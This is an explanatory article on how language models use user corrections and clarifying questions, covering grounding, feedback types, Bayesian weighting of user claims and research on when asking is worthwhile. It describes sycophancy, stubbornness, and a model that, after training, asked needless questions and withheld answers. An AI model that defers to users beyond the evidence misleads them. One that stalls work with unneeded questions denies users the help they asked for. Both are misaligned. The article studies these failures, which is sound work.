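# User corrections and clarifications as a signal for language models

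## What a user's correction is and what it can tell a model

A user correction is a user's statement that something a language model said or did is wrong. It may include the right version. Users also give clarifications, by answering a model's questions or explaining what they meant. A model can use corrections and clarifications to revise an answer immediately, and developers can store them or train later models on them. Users make mistakes too, so a system needs some way to decide how much to rely on what they say.

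In an invented exchange, a user asks an assistant when the city museum opens on Monday and what a ticket costs. The assistant runs a search, finds a page with the hours and prices of every museum in the city, and answers that the museum opens at ten and charges 12 euros. The user replies, "I meant the maritime museum. I'm a student, so that's not my price. And it's closed on Mondays." But the page lists Monday hours for the maritime museum, also starting at ten.

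A clarification is information from the user about what they meant or want, such as "I meant the maritime museum." Users sometimes volunteer clarifications, as here, and sometimes give them in reply to a clarifying question, such as "Which museum?", that the model asks before answering or acting. "It's closed on Mondays" is a correction that includes the right version, or what the user believes is the right version. A sentence can be both a correction and a clarification. With "No, I meant the maritime museum," the user rejects the answer and says what they wanted.

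### Where an answer can come from

The assistant had three sources to draw on: its parametric knowledge, retrieved evidence and the user. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from training alone. Retrieved evidence is text or data that a search or other tool places in the model's context, in this case the page of opening hours. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this division in an experiment that records a model's unaided answer to a multiple-choice question, then adds a right or wrong assertion from a user, a document or both. An outside assertion can lead the model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and nothing in the prompt indicates which will happen.

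A model's skill with one source of information does not carry over to another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on answering from memory and on keeping to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory, compared with 30.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two scored about the same with a supplied document, at 69.0% and 69.9%.

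### Two meanings of grounding

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, point out that NLP researchers use "grounding" to mean linking text to data or images, while cognitive scientists use it to mean the way two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate. A user's correction can help with either kind of grounding.

Factual grounding is the degree to which evidence available to the model, such as a document or an image, supports an answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses a pass-or-fail test in which a response passes only if the contents of the prompt support every claim that needs support. A response can pass and still be false. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) describes test cases in which the supported answer is always false, such as a context implying that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. A model that answers "Rome" has followed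 its context correctly. Similarly, the answer "it opens at ten" is grounded but may be false if it comes from an out-of-date museum page. The prompt also contains the user's own words, so on a literal reading of the rule, an answer that repeats a user's mistake is grounded too, which is why it matters which evidence supports an answer.

Conversational grounding is how two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), the classic account, describes a contribution to a conversation as having two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded dialogue, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On this account, Alan has not succeeded in asking his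 question until she has checked what he said and he has confirmed it. The standard is mutual belief that the understanding is good enough "for current purposes", and the absence of complaint does not ordinarily meet it. People look for positive signs, such as an "uh huh", continued attention or a next remark that fits.

A contribution that gets through this process joins the pair's common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that carry memories from one session to the next, and restates the rule that a contribution needs sufficient evidence of both understanding and acceptance to enter common ground. By that rule, "the city museum" never entered common ground in the example, because the assistant's answer showed the user which museum it had picked and the user rejected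 it.

A user who asks loosely and then corrects the model is not being careless. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to minimise the total effort of both parties, and it often takes less effort to say something rough and repair it than to compose a flawless request. Chandu and colleagues sketch a similar process for a machine, in which the person asks, the agent checks its understanding, and the person confirms or clarifies until they agree. The agent queries its data only after that agreement, whereas the museum assistant queried first.

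"I meant the maritime museum" repairs conversational grounding, while "it's closed on Mondays" bears on factual grounding. Either can succeed while the other fails. For example, user and assistant can agree on which museum they are discussing and both be wrong about its hours. Agreement is also hard to judge from a model's words. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) warn that a model can appear to understand by repeating the user's phrases, without sharing a plan or goal. The reply "Ah, the maritime museum" is therefore little evidence of understanding. It would be better evidence if the model went back and checked the right row of the price list.

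### Intention, private circumstances and the shared world

One of the user's three sentences is about what the user intended, one is about the user's private circumstances (being a student), and one is about a fact that anyone could check.

The user is usually the best source on their own intention, because no document records what they had in mind. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an airline agent for a "later" flight. Only the traveller can say what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's system, so the agent should not ask for it. They sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks, by where the missing information could be found. It was in the world in 89.1% of cases and with the user in 10.9%. Those tasks revolve around databases, so the user's share would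 presumably be larger in a task like drafting a speech.

Users are the authority on what they intend, but they may not have formed an intention yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature before stating a preference. They could state one in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. A quick answer from someone who has never thought about the feature may be closer to a guess than a report of what they want.

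Users also know private facts that the assistant has no access to, such as their enrolment. That advantage shrinks when something else has measured the same fact. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) describes a smartwatch whose motion signals indicate walking while its wearer reports sitting at a desk. People's reports differ from sensor records because people misremember, want to look good or prefer to keep something to themselves. Zhang, Qin and Chen stipulate in their experiments that the sensor is right, but nobody can do that for a real watch, so a conflict of this kind lowers confidence in the user's report without showing which is right.

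When a correction concerns a fact about the world, the user is one source among several. A user who says the museum is closed on Mondays may have gone there last week and found it closed, or may be thinking of another museum. A web page listing the museum's hours may be current or three years old. Being the user does not make the person's claim more likely to be true, though having been there would.

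### What users write when an answer falls short

Much of the feedback users give a model is unsolicited. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted it into five types. They read 223 conversations from a public collection of chats with language models and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 conversations, about a third of the total they read. The examples below continue the museum exchange.

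| Type | Example | What it tells the model | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "What are the hours of the maritime museum on Monday?" | The first answer missed; the new wording hints at why | 37 |
| Saying the answer is wrong | "That's not right." | One answer is out, with no replacement | 13 |
| Saying how to fix it | "No, it's closed on Mondays." | One answer is out, and here is a candidate to replace it | 18 |
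| Asking for what is missing | "And for students?" | The answer was on the right track but incomplete | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | The user is content | 9 |

Only the second and third types are strictly corrections. A user who rephrases doesn't say that anything is wrong, and a model has to compare the two versions to find out what changed. How much a model can learn from "that's not right" alone depends on how many answers were possible. It reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the museum opens on Monday, but rules out only one year if the question was when the museum was founded.

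Asking for what is missing is the least uniform type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call it "Ask for Clarification" and define it as the user wanting more from the model. They give "Are you sure?" as an example in their instructions to the model that finds such remarks automatically. A user who asks that doubts the answer, whereas one who asks "And for students?" accepts it and wants more information.

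Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, study the same behaviour using the theory of conversation. They call directly correcting a misunderstanding "repair", as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". A classifier labelled 18% of people's messages to AI assistants as repairs, compared with 3% in conversations where a human played the assistant. The two sets of conversations cover different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback. None of these counts includes errors that users notice but don't mention.

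Corrections also differ in how much they help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in good answers, such as by swapping one programming library for another. They then had a simulated user (a language model that plays the user in a test or in training) write complaints at three levels of detail: how to fix the error, what the problem is, or only that the answer is wrong. Researchers rely heavily on simulated users because planted errors come with known right answers, which real complaints usually lack.

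The five types describe the form of a remark, not its subject. In an example from the same work, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The remark has the form of an instruction for fixing the answer, but it expresses one person's preference, and the original recipe contained no error. The researchers used a model to classify real feedback, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. Roughly half of the feedback was therefore about the particular user or otherwise did not generalise.

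### Weighing a statement with Bayes' rule

A claim about the shared world is evidence, and Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, apply it to models' reactions to users' opinions. They start from the prior (how probable the claim was before the user spoke) and two further quantities: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. Writing out the rule once for "true" and once for "false" and dividing the first by the second cancels the common denominator and leaves the odds form:

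odds after the statement = likelihood ratio × odds before the statement

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if its content is true than if it is false. Suppose the page leaves the odds that the maritime museum is closed on Mondays at 1 to 4, and users are eight times as likely to say "it's closed" when it is closed as when it is open:

8 × 1/4 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 that the museum is closed, a probability of two thirds.

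The figure of eight is invented, and a realistic one would need measured rates of users' mistakes. But the rule still shows why it matters so much what a statement is about. Users rarely say "I meant the maritime museum" when they meant the other one, so the ratio for a statement of intention is usually enormous and the model can accept the statement. If users ask "Are you sure?" as often after right answers as after wrong ones, the ratio is 1 and the question should not change the model's confidence in its answer, however sternly they ask it.

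In a real conversation, nobody knows these numbers exactly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore use the rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted, and do not claim that models compute it. Atwell and colleagues ask the model for its own estimates and check whether its final belief follows from them. This check works even when nobody knows the right answer, but a model with an absurd prior can pass it.

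A model can miss the standard through sycophancy, which is moving further towards a user's claim than the support for it warrants, or through stubbornness, which is keeping an answer when the evidence or correction supplied warrants changing it. At odds of 2 to 1, it would be sycophantic to say "You're right, it's closed on Mondays" as settled fact, and stubborn to repeat that the museum opens at ten without acknowledging the correction. A reply that fits the odds would mention that the listing shows Monday opening, say that the user may well be right, and suggest calling ahead.

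Many researchers describe sycophancy as a bid for the user's approval, but Shapira and colleagues define it as giving a user's claim more weight than the support available at the time justifies, whatever the cause. By this definition, an assistant that fully accepts an unsupported claim that a museum is closed has erred even if the claim turns out to be true, while an assistant that makes a mistake because it relied on a credible source has not. The definition also puts sycophancy on the same scale as stubbornness, which is giving a claim too little weight. This affects how to test for either, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test made up only of false claims.

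## Deciding whether to ask the user a question

The museum assistant could have avoided its first mistake by asking "Which museum?" before it answered. Replying would have taken the user a few seconds, which would have been wasted if the assistant had already guessed the right museum. Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends on how confident the model already is, how reliable the reply will be, and how much the user minds being asked.

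### The value of asking

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the model can answer correctly once the intended meaning is clear. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the more likely meaning has probability p, a model that answers without asking should assume that meaning, and it will be right with probability p.

If the model asks first, the question costs c, and the reply names the intended meaning with probability r. When the reply agrees with the model's guess, there is nothing to decide. When it disagrees, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the reply is right at r(1 − p) to (1 − r)p, which favours the reply only if r is greater than p. So a model should follow the reply if r is greater than p and otherwise keep its guess. It ends up right with probability max(p, r), the larger of the two numbers, and the gain from asking is

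gain = max(p, r) − p − c

Let c be 0.05, which means that the user would accept one extra wrong answer in twenty to be spared the question.

| p (likelier meaning) | r (reply is right) | Right after asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The 0.81 figure is the share of users' definite replies that were correct in a product-search study. In the last row, the model's guess remains the more likely meaning, at 57%, even after a reply that contradicts it. No reply could change the answer, so asking gives the user no benefit to offset the 0.05 penalty.

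The model should ask when p, its probability of being right without asking, is below r − c, where r is the probability that the user's reply is right and c is the penalty for asking. With c at 0.05, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure if replies are always right, but only when it is less than 76% sure if replies are right 81% of the time. Unreliable replies therefore make asking no longer worthwhile in some cases where the model already has a fairly good guess.

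Higher stakes widen the set again, but only up to a point. If a mistake is ten times as bad and the question is no more trouble than before, c falls to 0.005 and the threshold rises from 76% to about 80%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the threshold can't rise above 81%, because beyond that the reply can't change what the model does, and asking doesn't help however high the stakes are.

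### Estimating the value during a conversation

Real requests often have more than two meanings, and nobody tells the model what p is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that estimates these quantities with a language model. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes several things the user might mean (five, in the question-answering tests) and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights, which do the job of p.
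2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each possible meaning. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts some questions. For each one it picks a possible meaning, simulates the reply of a user who had that meaning, updates the weights and scores the answer it would then give. The average over simulated replies, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
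4. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

Many earlier methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, even when the answer would stay the same. If the museum user had wanted only Monday's opening time, "Which museum?" would have settled what they meant without changing the answer, because the page lists ten o'clock for both museums. These methods would rate the question highly, while REVOIR would give it no value.

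Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two uncertainty-based methods on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, using GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, the other methods came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks for a user with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

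An assistant should also consider that the user may correct a wrong answer unprompted. Suppose that p = 0.6, replies are perfect, a correction carries the same 0.05 penalty as a question, and the wrong answer does no other harm. Asking first incurs the penalty every time. Answering first incurs it only in the 40% of cases where the guess is wrong, or 0.02 on average, so the assistant should answer first. It should ask first if the wrong action is hard to undo, such as making a booking or deleting a file.

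REVOIR made this adjustment. When simulated users could correct it, a version using the small model Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections. Every other method tested needed more. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and no real users took part. Its estimates of a reply's value are limited by how accurately it simulates people's replies.

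### Rewarding useful questions in training

REVOIR estimates the value of a question before asking it. During training, developers know the right answer, so they can measure that value after the question is asked. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses such a measurement as a reward in a training method called CIGAsk.

The model in training asks a question and a simulated user replies. A frozen model, which training does not change, then assigns a probability to the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once without it. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4, before scaling.

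One of their examples uses a table of deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019. The user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and wants the 2019 figure. A model that the researchers only prompted to clarify asks for more context. The simulated user replies that they are asking about the operating loss carryforward, which was already clear from the question. Still without the year, the model gives a wrong combined figure of 131,028. The model trained with CIGAsk asks which period the user means, and when the user replies December 31, 2019, it correctly answers 73,260.

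Li and colleagues got much better results when they froze the scoring model. When they let the model in training score its own questions instead, its word-overlap score on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous questions it asked the user about fell from 87% to 23%.

The log-ratio reward teaches a model what to ask, but it gives no signal in conversations where the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward, with a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request and penalties for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Without this second reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions. Without the log-ratio reward, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

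The trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so if the test questions have the same mix, about three in five of the questions it asked about were already clear. The simulated user also knew the intended meaning and answered cooperatively, so r was close to 1 throughout. Li and colleagues note that they have not tested noisier or human replies. A model trained with such a cooperative user would probably ask too often when replies are less reliable.

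### When a reply cannot help

The formula applies when the model can answer correctly once it knows which meaning is right. If it answers correctly only with probability k, whatever the meaning, the gain from asking shrinks to k(max(p, r) − p) − c. With p = 0.6, r = 0.81 and c = 0.05, asking is worthwhile only if k is above about a quarter. A user who explains which museum they meant has wasted their time if the assistant has no information about that museum.

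Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured how much clarifying a question improves a model's answers. They used 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators have labelled with their possible meanings. For example, the answer to "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. The researchers gave models either the original question or a version that spelled out one meaning, as a perfect clarification would. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 68.7% with the clarified version, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%.

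A model may also stick to one reading of a question even after the user clarifies that they meant another. When the question was rewritten to spell out the intended meaning, Qwen3-8B answered that meaning correctly 33.7% of the time, but 40.3% of its answers were correct for some meaning of the original question. In the 6.6% of cases that make up the difference, it had apparently answered a question that the user had just ruled out.

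Clarification is therefore useful when the uncertainty comes from the request and not from gaps in the model's knowledge, the model can answer correctly for the meaning the user picks, and it will switch to that meaning. Belief-augmented generation, a method that Baan and colleagues propose, is meant to check the first condition. The model answers the question ten times, then receives a new prompt with the ten answers and instructions to compare them. If the answers reflect different readings of the question, the model should ask the user which one they meant. If they give conflicting facts under one reading, it should abstain, and if they mostly agree, it should answer.

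The method raised accuracy for all six models tested. But in the Qwen3 models, most of the gain came from abstaining, and the accuracy figures exclude questions on which a model abstained. Gemini reached 68.4% to 69.8% with the method, depending on the prompt, compared with 67.4% when it had the same choice of strategies but not the ten answers. The researchers say that deciding whether to clarify or abstain remains difficult. Ten different answers to a question about a singer could mean that the question is ambiguous or that the model is guessing.

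### How often models ask

By default, models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but when asked to answer, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked most often, but included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

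Two features of the study make the gap look wider than it is. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came partly from overusing the label. The prompt for the answering task included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages questions. The models are also old now, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

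The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when Su and Cardie repeated the test with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models also became more likely to judge a question unambiguous, even though passages about several singers or several museums ought to expose an ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the mere presence of supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable. The museum assistant's mistake fits this pattern, since it answered when it had a page with the hours of every museum in the city.

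More reasoning doesn't seem to make models more likely to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary agent that could choose to ask questions, it asked very few at any reasoning effort above "low". They found similar trends in other recent reasoning models, and infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the request.

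In logs of real conversations, Shaikh and colleagues also found that AI assistants rarely asked for clarification. They did so in 2% of their turns, while users sought or offered clarification in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. This can substitute for a question, since a reply that covers every museum is likely to include the right one, but the user then has to find it.

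A rate of 2% isn't necessarily too low, because the people who played the assistant in the comparison data also clarified in only 2% of their turns, though on different tasks. The harm from failing to ask is clearer in the turns that follow. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of signalling one too.

To test whether models ask questions at the right moments, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests in those logs. Each request calls for a clarifying question, a follow-up question, or a plain answer. Models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that did. The labels depend on what users did after one model's answer, so a better answer might have made some of the questions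 unnecessary. But a 2% score leaves little doubt that models of that generation, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely asked when they should have.

### Training models to ask

Developers can train models out of this reluctance, and the results show why they have to be careful. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench from existing questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. They removed details needed for the answer, such as a patient's age, from 400 items and kept a checklist of what was missing. In another 400, they left the details in and added confident false claims that the model has to correct. A simulated user reveals missing details only when the tested model asks for them, and also grades the final answer.

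On the items with missing details, GPT-4.1 answered 49.5% correctly but collected everything on the checklist in only 11.8% of cases, so it often guessed, and often correctly. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2.5 model with rewards for asking about points on the checklist. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share of cases in which it collected everything rose from 21.4% to 67.9%.

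The trained model also began to ask unnecessary questions. On clearly specified tasks from another benchmark, the original model always answered directly, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time, and a second version, trained on false claims, did so 50% of the time. These percentages are rough, because every score on the clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that there were very few tasks. Still, a drop is to be expected. The training requests had missing details or false claims, and answering before the last turn brought the largest penalty, so the model had little chance to learn that some requests are complete.

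The same thing happened with a much larger model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, on tasks such as customer service, where a simulated user holds back some information. Some tasks explicitly required follow-up questions. Afterwards, the developers noticed Beam asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations unrelated to those tasks.

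Beam's developers responded by adding two automatic graders to the part of training that rewards helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The developers weighted each penalty by how often that grader's warnings agreed with human judgments. Reflection AI says the penalties reduced needless questions but gives no rates, so it is unclear how many remained or whether Beam also stopped asking some useful ones.

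### Charging for questions

A model that asks five questions may still reach the right answer, so accuracy alone does not show whether it asks too many. In RegretBench, a benchmark described in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model earns 1 point for settling on the meaning the simulated user had in mind. It loses points for the length of its output and for unhelpful questions, such as those it asks after the meaning is already clear.

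Regret is the difference between the model's score and that of a reference planner, a program that picks its questions from a map of the possible meanings. Dividing the regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately gives normalised regret. A model that matches the planner gets 0, and a model that does no better than answering at once gets 1. Here are four of the models, all with a cooperative simulated user:

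| Model | Questions per conversation | Found the intended meaning | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 84% | 0.66 | 0.56 |

K2-V2 almost never asked and found the right meaning only 39% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were equally successful, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions, and by this measure it did hardly better than if it had answered without asking. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest regret, gained less than half as much from asking as the planner did.

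The models in Ta and colleagues' study asked far more often than those in Su and Cardie's. The two rates aren't comparable, because Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible from the wording, and most of their models are newer. The size of the penalty for a confirming question is also a choice. It should probably be smaller for a medical assistant than for a shopping assistant, and a smaller penalty would move Llama 4 Scout up the ranking.

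RegretBench also tests the formula's lesson that unreliable replies make asking less valuable. Ta and colleagues reran two models with simulated users who gave vague or contradictory replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 questions per conversation with cooperative users to 2.3 with contradictory ones, and its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00, meaning that asking did no better than answering immediately. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate at about 77% but needed 2.5 questions instead of 1.6. Both models asked more when replies were bad, whereas under the formula they should ask less once r falls far enough.

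### How questions affect the user's checking

The drawbacks of asking a question discussed so far are that it takes the user's time and tries their patience. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found another drawback in a controlled experiment with 180 people. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

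Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and an open preference. In the smart-lock task, for example, installation had to happen within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. The faulty recommendations still respected the participant's stated preferences, so a participant who chose self-installation might get a lock they could install themselves but which would take two weeks to arrive.

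| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations whose error the participant named | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered clarifying questions read faster and accepted more recommendations. Some of this is the intended benefit of asking, because their recommendations matched their stated preferences and gave them less reason to ask for changes, while the other group's recommendations followed randomly chosen preferences. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations (13 points) as for correct ones (15 points). The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they named the error.

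The effect was strongest when the error lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of these recommendations, compared with 43% when the error lay elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of the first kind and 37% of the second, and both differences were significant. The group that answered no questions named the error in 38% of cases, about the same rate as when the error lay elsewhere, so participants seem to have scrutinized less mainly on the matters they had just discussed with the assistant.

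Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot separate them. Answering a question and seeing the reply reflected in the recommendation may make that part of the task feel settled, as conversational grounding normally does between people. Alternatively, a paragraph may simply look right to people because it matches a preference they stated. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they did not report trusting the assistant more in general. The decisions had no real consequences for participants, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

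If a system relies on users to catch its mistakes, a clarifying question can therefore improve the answer but make users less likely to correct what is still wrong with it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one answer in five breaks a requirement related to the question, and that asking lowers the chance that the user points this out from 37% to 23%. The lost corrections are then worth about 0.03 per question, which would raise c from 0.05 to 0.08. That increase is small compared with the gain of 0.16 in the earlier example, but it is enough to make many marginal questions not worth asking.

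Asking questions also changes how a system should interpret a user who raises no objection. Participants who were asked no questions were about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct recommendation as a faulty one. For those who were asked questions, the ratio was about 1.3 when the fault was close to what the assistant had asked about. Acceptance was therefore weak evidence of correctness without questions, and weaker still near the topics the questions covered. Even participants who later said they had spotted the specific problem left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

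These errors were also relatively easy to find, because participants could compare the recommendation with a list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified an error of this kind, while only one identified a factual error that required looking at the sources. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should run extra checks on the parts of an answer that it has asked about. In the smart-lock task, it would compare the delivery date with the deadline before recommending a lock that the user can install themselves.

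## How often users' replies are wrong, vague or missing

Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends partly on how often users answer correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested how well people answer a shopping system's questions about a product they have just seen. The 81% in the earlier examples comes from this study.

### Mistakes in yes-or-no answers

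Participants picked a category of Amazon products that they knew well, and the researchers assigned them a random product from it. They read its title and description and saw a picture. The product then disappeared, and the system tried to find it by asking whether various features were "relevant to the product you are looking for". Participants could answer yes, no or not sure. After each answer they saw the system's sixteen highest-ranked products, and they could stop at any time.

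For one group, the system used the answer that matched the description, even when participants gave a different one. For the other group, it used the participants' own answers.

| | System used the right answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
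| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |

Excluding "not sure" replies, 81% of answers were right in the first group and 87% in the second. The second group was wrong less often but answered nearly twice as many questions, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the mistakes misleading the system. The system chooses questions that split the likely products roughly in half, so a single wrong answer moves the right product into the less likely half. Half of the searches in the first group took seven questions or fewer. If each answer has an 87% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting seven right in a row is about 38%.

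People answered a small set of questions wrongly almost every time, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous. The error rate stayed about the same from the start of a conversation to the end. The reliability of a reply depends heavily on the question. Suppose people answer five questions in six correctly 95% of the time, and the sixth only 10% of the time. The average is 81%, but a system that dropped the sixth question would get right answers 95% of the time. If the system knew how people misread that question, it could keep the question and reverse the answers.

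Response time was little help in spotting mistakes. Participants took 7.1 seconds on average to give a wrong answer and 6.6 seconds to give a right one, but 10.8 seconds to say they were not sure. They seem to have been unaware of their mistakes.

Real shoppers may do worse because they haven't just read a description of the product they want, and may not have decided what they want. The researchers also removed participants who seemed to answer at random or who spent less than three seconds reading. But the system built its questions from a fixed template, and better wording might have prevented some of the errors.

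### True replies that don't help

A user's truthful answer can still make search results worse. Krasakis, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search*, studied about 8,100 exchanges, each made up of a search, one clarifying question and one answer from a crowd worker. They added the words of the question and answer to the original search, ran it on a simple search engine that matches words, and measured whether relevant documents ranked higher or lower than with the original search alone.

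| Answer to the clarifying question | Share of answers | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and nothing else | 4% | +7.9% |
| A longer answer containing "yes" | 16% | +16.0% |
| "No" and nothing else | 7% | −18.5% |
| A longer answer containing "no" | 47% | +20.5% |
| "I don't know" | 4% | −11.7% |

Most of the remaining answers were longer replies with neither "yes" nor "no", which improved the ranking by 11.8%.

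More than half of the answers were negative, but most of them also said what the user wanted, and these were the most helpful answers. Although a bare "no" rules out one possibility, it was harmful because the search engine added the words of the rejected question to the search, and so looked for what the user had turned down.

Adding a topic to the search sometimes improved the results even when the user had said no to it. One user searched for "all men are created equal", wanting to read about the drafting of the Declaration of Independence. The system asked if they wanted to learn about Thomas Jefferson, and they said no. Adding his name still improved the results, because documents about the drafting mention him.

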